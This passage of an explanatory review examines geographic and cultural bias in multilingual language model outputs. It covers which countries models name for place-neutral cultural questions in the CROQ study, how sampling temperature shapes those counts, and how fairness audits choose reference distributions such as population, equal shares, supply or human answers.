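# Geographic and cultural bias in multilingual language model outputs, and what it means for fairness audits

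## Multilingual models, questions without a place, and fairness audits

Geographic and cultural bias in a language model is a tendency for its output to favor some countries and the things people associate with them. In one form of this bias, a model answers questions about culture that don't specify a place by repeatedly naming the same few countries. This is called over-mention, which means that a model names a country or a cultural item (a dish, a dance, a festival) more often than expected from a stated baseline, such as the country's share of the world's population. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models open questions in 24 languages and found that, excluding countries where the language of the question is official, the models named Japan and the United States most often.

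### A question with no place in it

One question from that study is "What traditional dances exist?" In Spanish it could be "¿Qué bailes tradicionales existen?" and in Indonesian "Tarian tradisional apa saja yang ada?" None of the three versions names a country. Few people would be satisfied with an abstract reply, such as that people dance in circles, in lines and in pairs. Any concrete reply implies a place. Flamenco implies Spain, the marinera implies Peru, and kecak implies Bali and therefore Indonesia. A longer list adds places, but it still has to put one of them first and leave out most of the world.

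The language of the question narrows the choice of country, but some languages narrow it much more than others. Indonesian is the official language of one country. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) includes Equatorial Guinea as well as Mexico and Spain, so a person asking about dances in Spanish may be in Madrid or in Malabo. English hardly narrows the choice at all.

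A question is location-neutral if it neither names nor implies a country or region. Deciding which questions qualify takes some judgment, but *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a workable test. A question passes if it presupposes no particular country, culture, institution or identity, so that people from different backgrounds can each answer it from their own. A question that addresses the reader as a Japanese citizen and asks about the Japanese government's handling of COVID-19 fails. Another method is to delete the country name from questions that contain one, as *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) did with BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge. Deletion is not always enough, because a question like "What do people eat at Chuseok?" names no country but still implies Korea,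 where Chuseok is a harvest festival.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also had to stop models from giving abstract answers, so they added "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." to each question. This makes the answers easy to count but the question slightly artificial, since few people asking about dances would want a chatbot to pick the country.

### How a multilingual model learns and answers

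A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) comes next. A multilingual model does this for many languages with a single set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so what it learns from text in one language can affect its answers in another. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model trained on text in 1,811 languages. But the ability to handle a language is separate from knowledge of its speakers' culture, and *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) centres on this distinction.

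Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents. The resulting base model does little except continue text. If the text is a question about dances, a plausible continuation is another question about dances.

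Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good replies, and the model learns to imitate the replies. The Apertus team used about four million such pairs. Preference training comes next. In the classic version, which *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025) outlines, people rank several replies to the same prompt or choose between two. Their choices train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and developers then tune the first model towards replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation, which the Olmo 3 developers use, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. For most of its prompts, the Apertus team used an existing reward model instead of human judges to score candidate replies, which other language models had written. Olmo 3 then goes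 through a further stage of reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code.

Post-training uses a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining, but it comes last, and its data are exactly the kind of text the finished model has to produce. Either phase could therefore tilt a model towards certain countries, and testing only the finished model cannot show which one did.

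Pretraining text is spread very unevenly across languages. According to figures that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compiled, English makes up 44.8% of a 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Japanese, with about 126 million speakers, makes up 5.2%, and Hindi, with about 609 million, makes up 0.19%, so Japanese has roughly 130 times as much text per speaker. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of non-English web text, holds 589 billion words of Russian but only 51 billion of Vietnamese, its twelfth-largest language. The Apertus developers took most of their smaller languages from this collection in their natural proportions, so a model can cover 1,811 languages and learn very little from most of them.

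This has several causes. People publish online where they have internet access, schooling and a market, and a bilingual writer may well choose the language with more readers. Crawlers add to the skew because they start from a list of known addresses and follow links, so they can easily miss a community that few sites link to. Common Crawl (2025) has tried to repair some of this by asking volunteers for the addresses of sites in languages other than English. It reported receiving over 4,700 addresses from 67 people, a modest number for an archive of that size.

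Estimates of English's share of the web disagree. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites whose language is known. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that English makes up about 20% of all web pages and Chinese 19%. W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, which may explain part of the gap. The share that matters for a model is the one in the crawl it learns from, where English is much closer to the higher estimate. But a language's share doesn't measure how much of the text is about a particular country or written by people who live there. English pages discuss Japanese food at length, and much of what a model learns about Ghana may come from people who have never been there.

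Then there is the step from probabilities to an actual answer. The model computes the probabilities for the next token, the software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The pick is usually a weighted draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leader. If option *i* has probability *p_i*, then at temperature *T* its chance of selection is

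*p_i*^(1/*T*) / Σ_j *p_j*^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all options. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Below 1, the gaps widen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply has got as far as "One well-known traditional dance comes from" and that only five countries can follow:

| Temperature | Spain | India | Ireland | Ghana | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
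| 0.5 | 40% | 28% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 26% | 8% | 2% | 0.3% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Spain leads India by five percentage points in the first row. At temperature 0.2, Spain comes up two and a half times as often as India, and at temperatures near zero every user who asks gets an answer about Spain. Many systems also discard the least likely options before sampling. A rule that keeps only the most likely options until their probabilities add up to 90% would remove Peru from the first row, so no user would ever get it as an answer. Once the model has named a country, everything that follows matches it, including the dance, the costume and the city.

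So a count of countries in outputs depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Anyone who asks each question once, at a low temperature, can mistake a near-tie for a strong preference. The Apertus team used the same effect when it set the temperature to 1 to get varied replies for its preference data.

### What a fairness audit tests

A fairness audit is a structured test of whether a system treats groups, places or languages differently without good reason. The auditor decides which groups to compare, writes prompts that are alike except for the group or the language, collects the outputs, measures some property of them and compares the results with a reference. The last step is to judge whether any difference has a good reason, which no measurement can determine. Developers audit their own models. The Apertus team, for example, ran BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a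 model relies on social stereotypes, when it compared mixtures of fine-tuning data. Academic researchers audit models that other people built, often without access to the training data. A company that wants to deploy a model, or an authority that supervises it, can also commission an audit.

What auditors look for depends on the kind of harm. *Back to the Communities* (2025) defines representational harm as harm from how a system portrays a community, such as through stereotypes or demeaning depictions, or from its failure to portray the community at all. It defines allocational harm as harm that arises when a system influences who gets resources or opportunities, such as welfare benefits or jobs, and puts some communities at a disadvantage.

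Medicine supplies an example of each. *mFARM* (2025) tests models that support clinical decisions by comparing the average probability they assign to a favourable outcome, such as a recommended treatment, across patient groups. If the probability is consistently lower for one group, its members are less likely to get the treatment, which is an allocational harm. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tests a model of clinical language for representational harm, which concerns how the model portrays patients rather than who gets treated. It places descriptions such as "Black female" or "Hispanic male" in clinical sentences and compares how probable the model makes certain words for each group, with white men as the reference.

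Fairness research has long concentrated on allocation. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, give two reasons: the systems that first caused concern made predictions for hiring, lending and parole, and a distribution of loans is easier to quantify than a portrayal. The harm in the dance question is representational, at least at first, because a user in Accra who hears about flamenco loses no money. If a travel company builds its recommendations on the same model, the same bias could send customers and their spending to a few countries, which would make the harm allocational too.

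This distinction is easy to miss because counts of countries look like a distribution of loans. Unlike a loan, a mention is not clearly a benefit, so more mentions are not clearly better. A country can come up often, but always in connection with war. An audit of geographic bias therefore has to measure separately how often a country appears in a model's output, how favourably the output portrays it, and how accurately the output describes it.

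The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A model might almost never name Ghana when a prompt leaves the place open, yet describe the kpanlogo, a dance from Accra, correctly and respectfully when asked about Ghanaian dances. It might name Japan very often and get the details wrong. A reply that places flamenco in Portugal mentions the country and makes a factual error, but contains nothing unfavourable. Accurate portrayals can still be harmful because, as Engelmann and Susser argue, they can help keep a group in a low position. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as a harmful de-emphasis relative to some better alternative, so an auditor who finds a place absent would still need to argue that the absence is harmful by that comparison.

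The separation also has a practical reason. A question has to name Ghana to test whether a model knows Ghanaian dances, but measuring how often the model mentions Ghana unprompted requires questions that don't name it. A high score on a test of cultural knowledge is therefore not evidence for or against over-mention.

### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

All three questions use countries to stand for cultures. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compares cultural groups by country and notes that this is the norm in research on language technology. Countries are convenient because they have population figures, national surveys and official languages, and a program can recognise their names. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also use countries this way, but concede that it may oversimplify.

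National borders don't always match cultural ones. The Basque region lies on both sides of the Pyrenees, so their study treats both Spain and France as home countries for questions in Basque. An answer about the Parisian cancan would then count as local. India contains many cultures, but the same study treats it as the home country for Hindi, Bengali and Assamese alike. An answer to a question in Assamese therefore also counts as local if it mentions bhangra, a dance from Punjab, at the other end of the country. BLEnD avoids this problem in one case by listing Assam as its own answer category, alongside Greece and Algeria.

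The language of the prompt is an even rougher guide. Rystrøm and colleagues treat a prompt in Danish as if it came from a Dane, which is nearly always right. A prompt in Portuguese could come from Portugal or Brazil, and they keep that ambiguity on purpose to see which country a model defaults to when the prompt doesn't specify one.

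## Which countries models name when no place is given

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues built a dataset called CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions) to find out which places models choose. It has 1,320 questions on 11 topics, including food and leisure, the arts, politics, health and the economy. The topics are divided into 66 subtopics, such as dance or manners and etiquette. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 draft the questions, then checked them by hand to remove repetitions and accidental references to a location.

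Eight models answered every question in 24 languages, and each question came with the instruction "Choose yourself the place". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Cohere's Command R, Mistral's Magistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp. They gave 10,560 answers per language, or about 253,000 in all. GPT-4o-mini also acted as the judge, reading each answer and listing up to five countries. The results count mentions, so an answer that compares Japan with Peru adds one to each country's total.

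The counts come from prompts that told models to pick, and their choices may differ in ordinary conversation. Each model answered each question only once per language, at its default settings, so small gaps between countries could easily reverse on a second run.

### The pull of the question's language

The researchers call a mention "own-country" if it names a country where the language of the question is official, such as Peru in answer to a question in Spanish, and "foreign" if it names any other country. Own-country mentions are much more common, with between 43 and 78 per 100 questions, depending on the model, and 66 on average across the languages.

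The table shows ten of the 24 languages. The figures for Japan and the United States are mentions across all eight models, and the last column is the average number of distinct countries and regions named per model.

| Language | Share of web text | Own-country mentions per 100 questions | Answers with no country | Japan | United States | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.8% | 31 | 2% | 2,893 | 2,028 (own) | 157 |
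| Russian | 6.1% | 36 | 2% | 1,423 | 657 | 146 |
| Chinese | 5.2% | 48 | 2% | 2,064 | 1,460 | 142 |
| Portuguese | 2.1% | 73 | 3% | 479 | 442 | 114 |
| Korean | 0.78% | 59 | 15% | 1,064 | 1,308 | 112 |
| Hindi | 0.19% | 70 | 16% | 94 | 104 | 56 |
| Catalan | 0.17% | 72 | 1% | 213 | 339 | 121 |
| Swahili | 0.010% | 78 | 1% | 230 | 389 | 89 |
| Hausa | 0.0027% | 51 | 31% | 30 | 99 | 49 |
| Assamese | 0.0025% | 83 | 1% | 41 | 53 | 41 |

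Assamese questions produce the most own-country mentions and English questions the fewest, even though English is official in dozens of countries. Hausa's figure of 51 is moderate only because nearly a third of the answers named no country that the judge could identify.

An own-country mention can refer to a country other than the user's. In Portuguese, Brazil accounts for 80% of own-country mentions, so Portugal, Angola and Mozambique together account for at most 20%. In French, France accounts for 78%. Mentions are more evenly spread in Spanish, where Mexico accounts for 41%, and in Arabic, where Egypt accounts for 22%. A user in Luanda who asks in Portuguese will mostly get answers about Brazil, which CROQ counts as own-country answers. The total for own-country mentions does not show this concentration.

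The same pattern appears in tasks largely unrelated to CROQ. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines questions about institutions such as taxes and labour unions, and finds a stable link between the language of a prompt and the country whose institutions the answer assumes. As with CROQ, English is less closely tied to a single country.

Models show a similar pattern when they write fiction. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages and recorded where the main character came from. In Hindi stories, 84% of the characters whose origin was clear came from South Asia. In Portuguese stories, 80% came from Latin America, and in Ukrainian stories, 78% came from Europe. English is again the exception, with 37% from Latin America and 33% from North America. The researchers suggest that developers'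 efforts to represent Latin Americans in the United States may have raised the Latin American share.

### The short list of foreign countries

Excluding mentions of a language's own country, a few countries account for much of the rest. Japan averages 577 foreign mentions per language, the United States 414, India 197, China 170 and France 153. Italy, Germany, Britain, Brazil and Mexico each average between 77 and 102. Egypt averages 56 and Russia only 33, although Russian has more web text than any language except English.

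These averages combine very different rates. Japan comes up in roughly a quarter of the English answers but in fewer than one in a hundred of the Hindi ones. The word "obsessed" in the paper's title fits the English answers much better than the Hindi ones.

The languages do rank foreign countries similarly. Japan and the United States are both foreign countries for 22 of the 24 languages, and in all 22, one of these two is the most mentioned foreign country among the twelve that the researchers tabulate. The two countries take both first and second place in 18 of the 22. In German, Italy ranks second, ahead of the United States, and in Catalan, Hausa and Assamese, China ranks second, narrowly ahead of Japan.

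Lower down the list, nearby countries and those that speak a related language matter more. In Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese, models name Brazil almost as often as the United States. In Azerbaijani, they mention Russia 119 times, almost as often as Japan (123). Russia gets at most 97 mentions in any other language for which it is a foreign country.

 

### Whether Japan comes first

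The evidence that models name a short list of countries is stronger than the evidence that Japan leads it. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write at one point that Japan is the most-mentioned foreign country in six of the eight models, but in their table it leads in five, the United States leads in two, and one is a tie.

Japan's 13,261 foreign mentions include 2,893 from English, where mentions of the United States don't count as foreign. A fairer comparison leaves out English and Japanese. In the remaining 22 languages, Japan has 10,368 mentions and the United States has 8,782, and each leads in 11. Several of these leads are small, such as 104 to 94 in Hindi and 330 to 307 in Greek, so the even split is only approximate.

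Even English answers mention Japan about 1.4 times as often as the United States, so dropping English removes some of the best evidence for the original claim about Japan along with the unfair comparison.

Japan's lead also depends on how much text a language has online. Japan leads in all six of the 22 languages that each make up more than 1% of web text (Chinese, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian and German). In the other 16, the United States leads in 11, with 4,841 mentions to Japan's 4,242. The languages still share the same short list of countries after this recount.

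### More web text, more countries

Models name more places in languages with more web text. On average, a model named 157 distinct countries and regions in English and 38 in Amharic. Languages' share of Common Crawl and the number of places named in them had a Spearman correlation of 0.843, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the languages in the same order. For single models, the correlation ranged from 0.629 to 0.808.

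The ordinary linear correlation is only 0.498. English probably explains much of the difference, since it has seven times as much web text as Russian but yields only 11 more places.

When models name few countries in a language with little text, the cause may not be ignorance of the world. If most answers in Assamese are about Assam or India, few are left in which a rarer country could appear. The same is true of Hausa, where many answers name no country. Languages with similar amounts of text can also differ a lot. Catalan and Hindi have nearly equal shares of text, but models named 121 places in Catalan and 56 in Hindi. Galician has about a seventh of Hindi's share, yet models named 113 places in it. Perhaps models carry over what they learned from Spanish and Portuguese.

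The number of places named also varies by model. Across all languages, Command R named 120 places on average and Qwen3-Next named 79. In Hindi, Claude 3.5 Haiku named 18 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp named 107.

A long list of places can still be a lopsided one, so the researchers also report normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the mentions are spread. If a share *p_i* of the mentions goes to place *i*, and *n* places come up at all, the usual formula is

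−Σ_i *p_i* log *p_i* / log *n*

The score is 1 when all places get equal shares and approaches 0 when one place gets nearly all of the answers. English scores 0.69 and Hausa 0.10. Portuguese answers name more places than Swahili answers (114 versus 89) but score lower (0.42 versus 0.50), which is consistent with Brazil's dominance in Portuguese.

### Other questions bring up other countries

The countries that models favour change with the task. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from BLEnD to name no country and offered four answers to each, all valid in some culture. A question about food might have a Greek, an Ethiopian, a Korean and a British answer, and the model had to choose one. The benchmark has 304 questions and covers 12 cultures. The researchers rotated the order of the answers, because models often favour an answer for its position, and corrected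 for how often each culture appeared among the options.

If the models treated all 12 cultures equally, each would get 8.3% of the choices. Averaged over six models, Britain got 18.2% and the United States 17.0%, while Ethiopia and northern Nigeria got 3.0% each. Japan was not included, so these results can't be used to check its lead. Britain's first place is striking, given that it averages only 87 foreign mentions per language in CROQ. This may be partly because the benchmark appears to be in English, which would make Britain an own country by CROQ's definition. The format also differs, since the models choose from a list that can include places they would rarely name unprompted.

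Model recommendations tend to favour the United States. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that models consistently put it among their top three travel destinations and top three wine regions, whichever group of users the prompt described. For weekend city trips, however, DeepSeek clearly favoured Europe.

Models choose Asian examples more often than people do in some tasks and less often in others. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) asked people and models to pick a successful country and write about it. Models picked an Asian country 57% to 100% of the time, compared with 47% for people. When the task was to name ten Olympic swimmers, 28% of the swimmers people named were Asian, a higher share than for any model.

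In the stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, East Asia accounts for only 1.4% to 2.5% of characters in the nine languages other than Chinese. Prompts that specified the character's origin alone give each region a little over 1%, so models rarely produced East Asian characters when the prompt left the origin open. Japan is prominent in answers about culture, but it is not a default setting for fiction. An audit that uses only one kind of question could easily mistake the countries favoured in those answers for the ones the model favours in general.

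### The same famous people in ten languages

Other answers besides countries also recur across languages. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked models questions such as "Who is the greatest artist?" in different languages to see whether the answers would change. They were looking for a "superstar effect", a term from research on sales for when a few products take most of the demand and many others share the rest.

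The study formed questions by combining 15 professions, broadly defined to include "leader" and "person", with five adjectives such as "greatest" and "most famous". GPT-4o translated the questions into the ten most spoken languages. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B each answered every version five times, for a total of 11,250 responses, or 750 per profession. GPT-4o translated the answers back into English, and a program extracted the names of people, nearly six per response on average.

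The most common names hardly varied by language. Newton was the most frequently named mathematician in all ten languages, and Shakespeare the most frequently named writer. In every profession, at least one person appeared in more than two thirds of the responses. Leonardo da Vinci appeared in 93% of the responses about artists, followed by Picasso (68%) and Michelangelo (63%). Alan Turing appeared in 96% of the responses about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96% of those about economists.

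Answers about politics varied more across languages. Gandhi was the most frequent political figure in six languages, but Mao Zedong was named most in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. The models named 384 different poets, the most of any field, compared with 85 economists. They also tended to give similar lists in languages with similar vocabularies, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.53 depending on the model.

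Goethals and Rhue summarise the inequality with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. If *x_i* is the number of responses that name person *i*, *n* is the number of people named and *μ* is the average of the *x_i*, then

*G* = Σ_i Σ_j |*x_i* − *x_j*| / (2*n*²*μ*)

A value of 0 means everyone comes up equally often, and values near 1 mean a few people get almost all the mentions. For the 15 professions, the value is between 0.85 and 0.89.

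These values are weaker evidence of a superstar effect than they seem, because the calculation includes only people whom at least one model named. If ten artists get ten mentions each, *G* is 0. If the models also name 90 other artists once each, *G* rises to 0.43, even though the answers are more varied. The percentages for individual names are better evidence, and they are high enough to show the effect without the coefficient.

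A superlative question also invites a famous answer, unlike "What traditional dances exist?" Many people would probably say Leonardo too, but the study has no human answers for comparison. It does show that models usually still give the most famous names when asked in Hindi or Arabic.

It conflicts with CROQ on one point. Urdu has less web text than French, but its answers were more varied, with 918 different names compared with 468 for French. Some of that variety may come from garbled or inconsistently translated names. The extraction was imperfect, since "Tim Berners" and "Lee" appear as two people in the list of top computer scientists.

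### Evidence from newer models

The models in both studies are no longer current. Those in the superstar study date from 2024 or earlier, and several of CROQ's eight were small, cheap versions even when new. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of CROQ on the latest models, so it is unclear whether they still favour Japan.

The broader pattern does appear in models from the first half of 2026. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 12 languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims, such as the radio and the telephone. The models usually acknowledged the dispute. Only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers presented one claim as settled fact and left out all the rivals.

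The language of the question still affected who appeared in the answers. Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor of radio, came up in 85% of the answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. The share of answers naming Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, was 19 percentage points higher in Chinese, and the share naming the Brazilian aviator Santos-Dumont was 15 points higher in Portuguese. Bell, Newton, the Wright brothers and Marconi appeared in 98% to 100% of the answers whatever the language. Guey and colleagues found that asking in a claimant's own language raised the odds of a mention by about 80%, after adjusting for factors such as answer length.

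This is similar to what CROQ found for countries, where a few names come up in every language and the rest depend heavily on the language of the question. It also qualifies the superstar study, since a less famous figure can appear alongside the famous one when the question is in certain languages. Marconi's rate barely changes in Russian, so a count of only the top name would miss Popov's gain.

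The names models give fictional characters show a similar split. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026) lists the most common ones in each language. Gemini Flash Lite's most common name, Elias, recurs across languages, while Gemma's, Tiber, is confined to one.

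## Over-mentioned compared with what: choosing a reference distribution

In CROQ, Japan averages 577 foreign mentions per language and India 197. Whether Japan is over-mentioned depends on how many mentions it should get. Deciding that requires a reference distribution, an outside standard that gives every country an expected share of the mentions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues do not use one, and compare countries, languages and models only with one another.

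Japan is over-mentioned relative to India whether the reference distribution is proportional to population or equal across countries, but the choice greatly changes the size of the excess. Japan gets about three times as many mentions as India, so with an equal reference it is over-mentioned by a factor of about three. With a population reference the factor is about 35, because India has about 12 times Japan's population.

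In other cases, whether a country counts as over-mentioned depends more on the reference distribution. Suppose a model makes 1,000 country mentions, spread across four countries. The table compares each country's share of those mentions with its share of the four countries' combined population and with an equal share of 25%. Each ratio is the model's share divided by the reference share, so a ratio above 1 means over-mention.

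| Country | Mentions | Model's share | Population share | Ratio | Equal share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 400 | 0.40 | 0.057 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| United States | 350 | 0.35 | 0.159 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| India | 200 | 0.20 | 0.677 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Nigeria | 50 | 0.05 | 0.107 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The model over-mentions Japan and the United States under both references. But the country it under-mentions most is India when measured against population, and Nigeria when measured against equal shares. A developer trying to close the widest gap would add Indian examples under the population reference and Nigerian examples under the equal-share reference.

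### Equal shares, population and supply

Giving every country an equal share of mentions values their cultures equally, whatever their size. This method needs no data and suits tests such as DiSCo, which have a fixed list of valid answers. But it makes the shares depend on political borders. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would get as many mentions as India, while Assam would get an equal share only if it became independent.

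A reference distribution based on population gives equal weight to each person instead of each state. It would give India and China more than a third of all mentions and most island states almost none. For many questions this is a strange standard, because there is no reason why the number of dances worth mentioning in a country should grow in proportion to its population.

Travel advice raises the same doubt. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) collected 280 answers to prompts of the form "I like museums. Which city should I visit?", varying the interest. London accounted for every mention of Northern Europe and Paris for 94% of those of Western Europe, although each city has less than 10% of its region's population. A museum lover presumably cares more about museums than about population, but Stockholm and Copenhagen have museums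 too, and it's hard to think of a reference under which London should get every mention. Eight of the 22 world regions, including Western, Central and Eastern Africa and the Caribbean, never came up. Zero mentions is too few under any reference that expects at least a few, so this finding depends less on the choice of reference than a ratio of 0.5 would.

Sometimes an auditor can count the supply of what the user asked for. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) compares university recommendations with each country's share of the available universities. The United States has 13% of them, about three times its share of the world's population, so a model can recommend American universities well beyond the population share without over-mentioning them relative to supply. Supply seems to me the most sensible reference where it can be counted, although it reflects whatever inequality produced it, since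 rich countries can afford more universities. Dances can't be counted this way, because nobody has a full list and any count would depend on whether flamenco is one dance or dozens.

### Speakers of the prompt's language

A person who asks a question in Spanish is more likely to live in Peru than in Poland. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the number of English speakers in each country as the reference for English prompts, and suggests doing the same with other languages.

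In the CROQ results, Brazil receives 80% of the own-country mentions in Portuguese and France receives 78% in French, but this reference predicts very different shares for the two. Brazil has about 70% of the combined population of Brazil, Angola, Mozambique and Portugal, and a larger share of the Portuguese speakers, since many Angolans and Mozambicans speak other languages, so its 80% is roughly what the reference predicts. France's 78% is far higher than predicted because most French speakers live elsewhere, many of them in Africa.

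However, the data are poor. Schwöbel and colleagues point out that speaker numbers are often self-reported, include second-language speakers of very different ability, and are missing for much of central Africa. Countries without data drop out of the audit, and these tend to be the ones an auditor would worry about.

The reference also favors insular answers. Nearly all Hindi speakers live in India, so a model that answered every Hindi question with an Indian example would match the reference almost perfectly. By that standard, the Hindi answers in CROQ name foreign countries too often.

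### The text a model learned from

Comparing outputs with the training text separates the bias a model inherits from the bias it adds. If Japan made up 10% of the country names in the text and 40% of those in the output, training or sampling must have amplified its share. The training text is a poor standard of fairness, though, because web text is itself imbalanced, and a model that reproduced those imbalances exactly would pass. Most developers also don't publish their training text, so outsiders can usually make this comparison only for open models.

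The distribution of country mentions in training text also differs a lot from the distribution of population. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and found a correlation of 0.52 between a country's count and its population. The same study tried to predict the locations of places from language models' internal states. Errors were smaller for countries that the text named more often, but did not correlate with population.

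A model learns from different texts at different stages, so an audit that compares outputs with "the training text" needs to specify which text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, generated 20,000 stories with four current models and found that 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara, turned up in 88.3% of them. These words are rare in pretraining data and published literature, but they occur in preference data that all four models had probably learned from. An auditor who compared the stories with pretraining text would conclude that training had created the pattern from almost nothing. Compared with the preference data, where lighthouse stories are also a small minority, the pattern looks more like amplification.

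### What people answer

A model that keeps mentioning flamenco may just be answering as most people would. The natural way to check is to compare its answers with human answers to the same question, which are the most obvious reference missing from CROQ.

The difficulty is deciding which humans to ask. Yoon, Feinberg and colleagues (2004), in *Category Norms as a Function of Culture and Age*, asked 216 American and 200 Chinese adults to write down the first five examples that came to mind in 105 categories, one of which was simply countries. To compare two groups, they estimated each item's share of the answers and calculated the Hellinger affinity,

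Σ_i √(*p_i* *q_i*)

where *p_i* and *q_i* are the shares of item *i* in the two groups. The value is 1 if the groups answer identically and 0 if their answers have nothing in common. For countries, younger and older Americans scored 0.91, and younger and older Chinese 0.89. Between Americans and Chinese the score was only about 0.4 in both age groups. For types of dance it was 0.59 among the young and 0.37 among the old, and for cities it was 0.20 and 0.08.

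These were well-educated people in Ann Arbor and Beijing more than twenty years ago, so the numbers are of limited use today. But they make it hard to speak of a single human answer. A researcher who pooled the two groups would get a distribution that describes neither, and could shift it towards China just by recruiting more people in Beijing.

People also know their own country best. In *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory*, Macedo, Oyarzun and colleagues (2026) gave 41,070 online volunteers a multiple-choice quiz about famous people. The volunteers got 65% of answers right when the person came from their own country and 54% otherwise, and a gap of about ten percentage points remained after adjusting for factors such as the player's age and the famous person's occupation. Opinions about countries' importance differ even more. *We Made History* asked 6,185 students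 in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country had contributed. Swiss students said 11% and Russian students 61%, and the 35 national averages added up to 1,156%.

This home advantage can be useful. If Peruvians mostly name Peruvian dances, a model that answers Peruvians with Peruvian dances is behaving as people do. But the model often doesn't know where the user is, and then someone has to decide again whether to weight the answers from different countries by population, equally, or by number of users.

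Existing survey data are useful mainly for questions with fixed options. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) takes its human distributions from the World Values Survey, which has answers from more than 1,000 people in each country it covers. The share of people choosing each option can be compared directly with the model's. I know of no survey on that scale that asks people an open question such as "What traditional dances exist?"

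Instead of comparing shares, researchers can also ask people whether they recognise themselves in the output. *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) did this with two now long-outdated image generators. People in 27 countries rated how well pictures made from prompts without a country name reflected their surroundings. In 25 countries the average was below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Japan's 1.95 was the second lowest. But one picture of a house can't look both Greek and Finnish, so some low ratings are unavoidable when people everywhere rate the same pictures.

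### Who uses the system

Liu and colleagues suggest the countries a model's users come from as another possible reference. A company serving mostly Indonesians has good reason to care whether its model's answers suit them, and the world's population matters little for this purpose. But this reference is hard to apply from outside if only the company knows where its users are.

A reference distribution based on a chatbot's users is also circular. If the chatbot works badly for Nigerians, few Nigerians will use it, and the reference share of Nigerian examples will then be low. And users don't always want examples from their own country. Someone in Osaka who asks which dances exist may already know the Japanese ones.

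### A formal measure of under-mention

Schwöbel and colleagues were the first to formalize the problem fully for models that generate text from left to right. Zhou and colleagues had already counted how often an older kind of model, which fills in blanks, predicted each country, and related the shortfalls to national income. Schwöbel and colleagues added a score that developers can also train a model to reduce.

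The study measured the probability the model assigned to each of 127 countries as the continuation of "I live in". For names of several tokens, it multiplied the tokens' probabilities, and for countries with alternative names, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", it added the names' probabilities. It then rescaled the results so that the 127 probabilities summed to 1. This method required no text generation, so sampling settings didn't affect the results.

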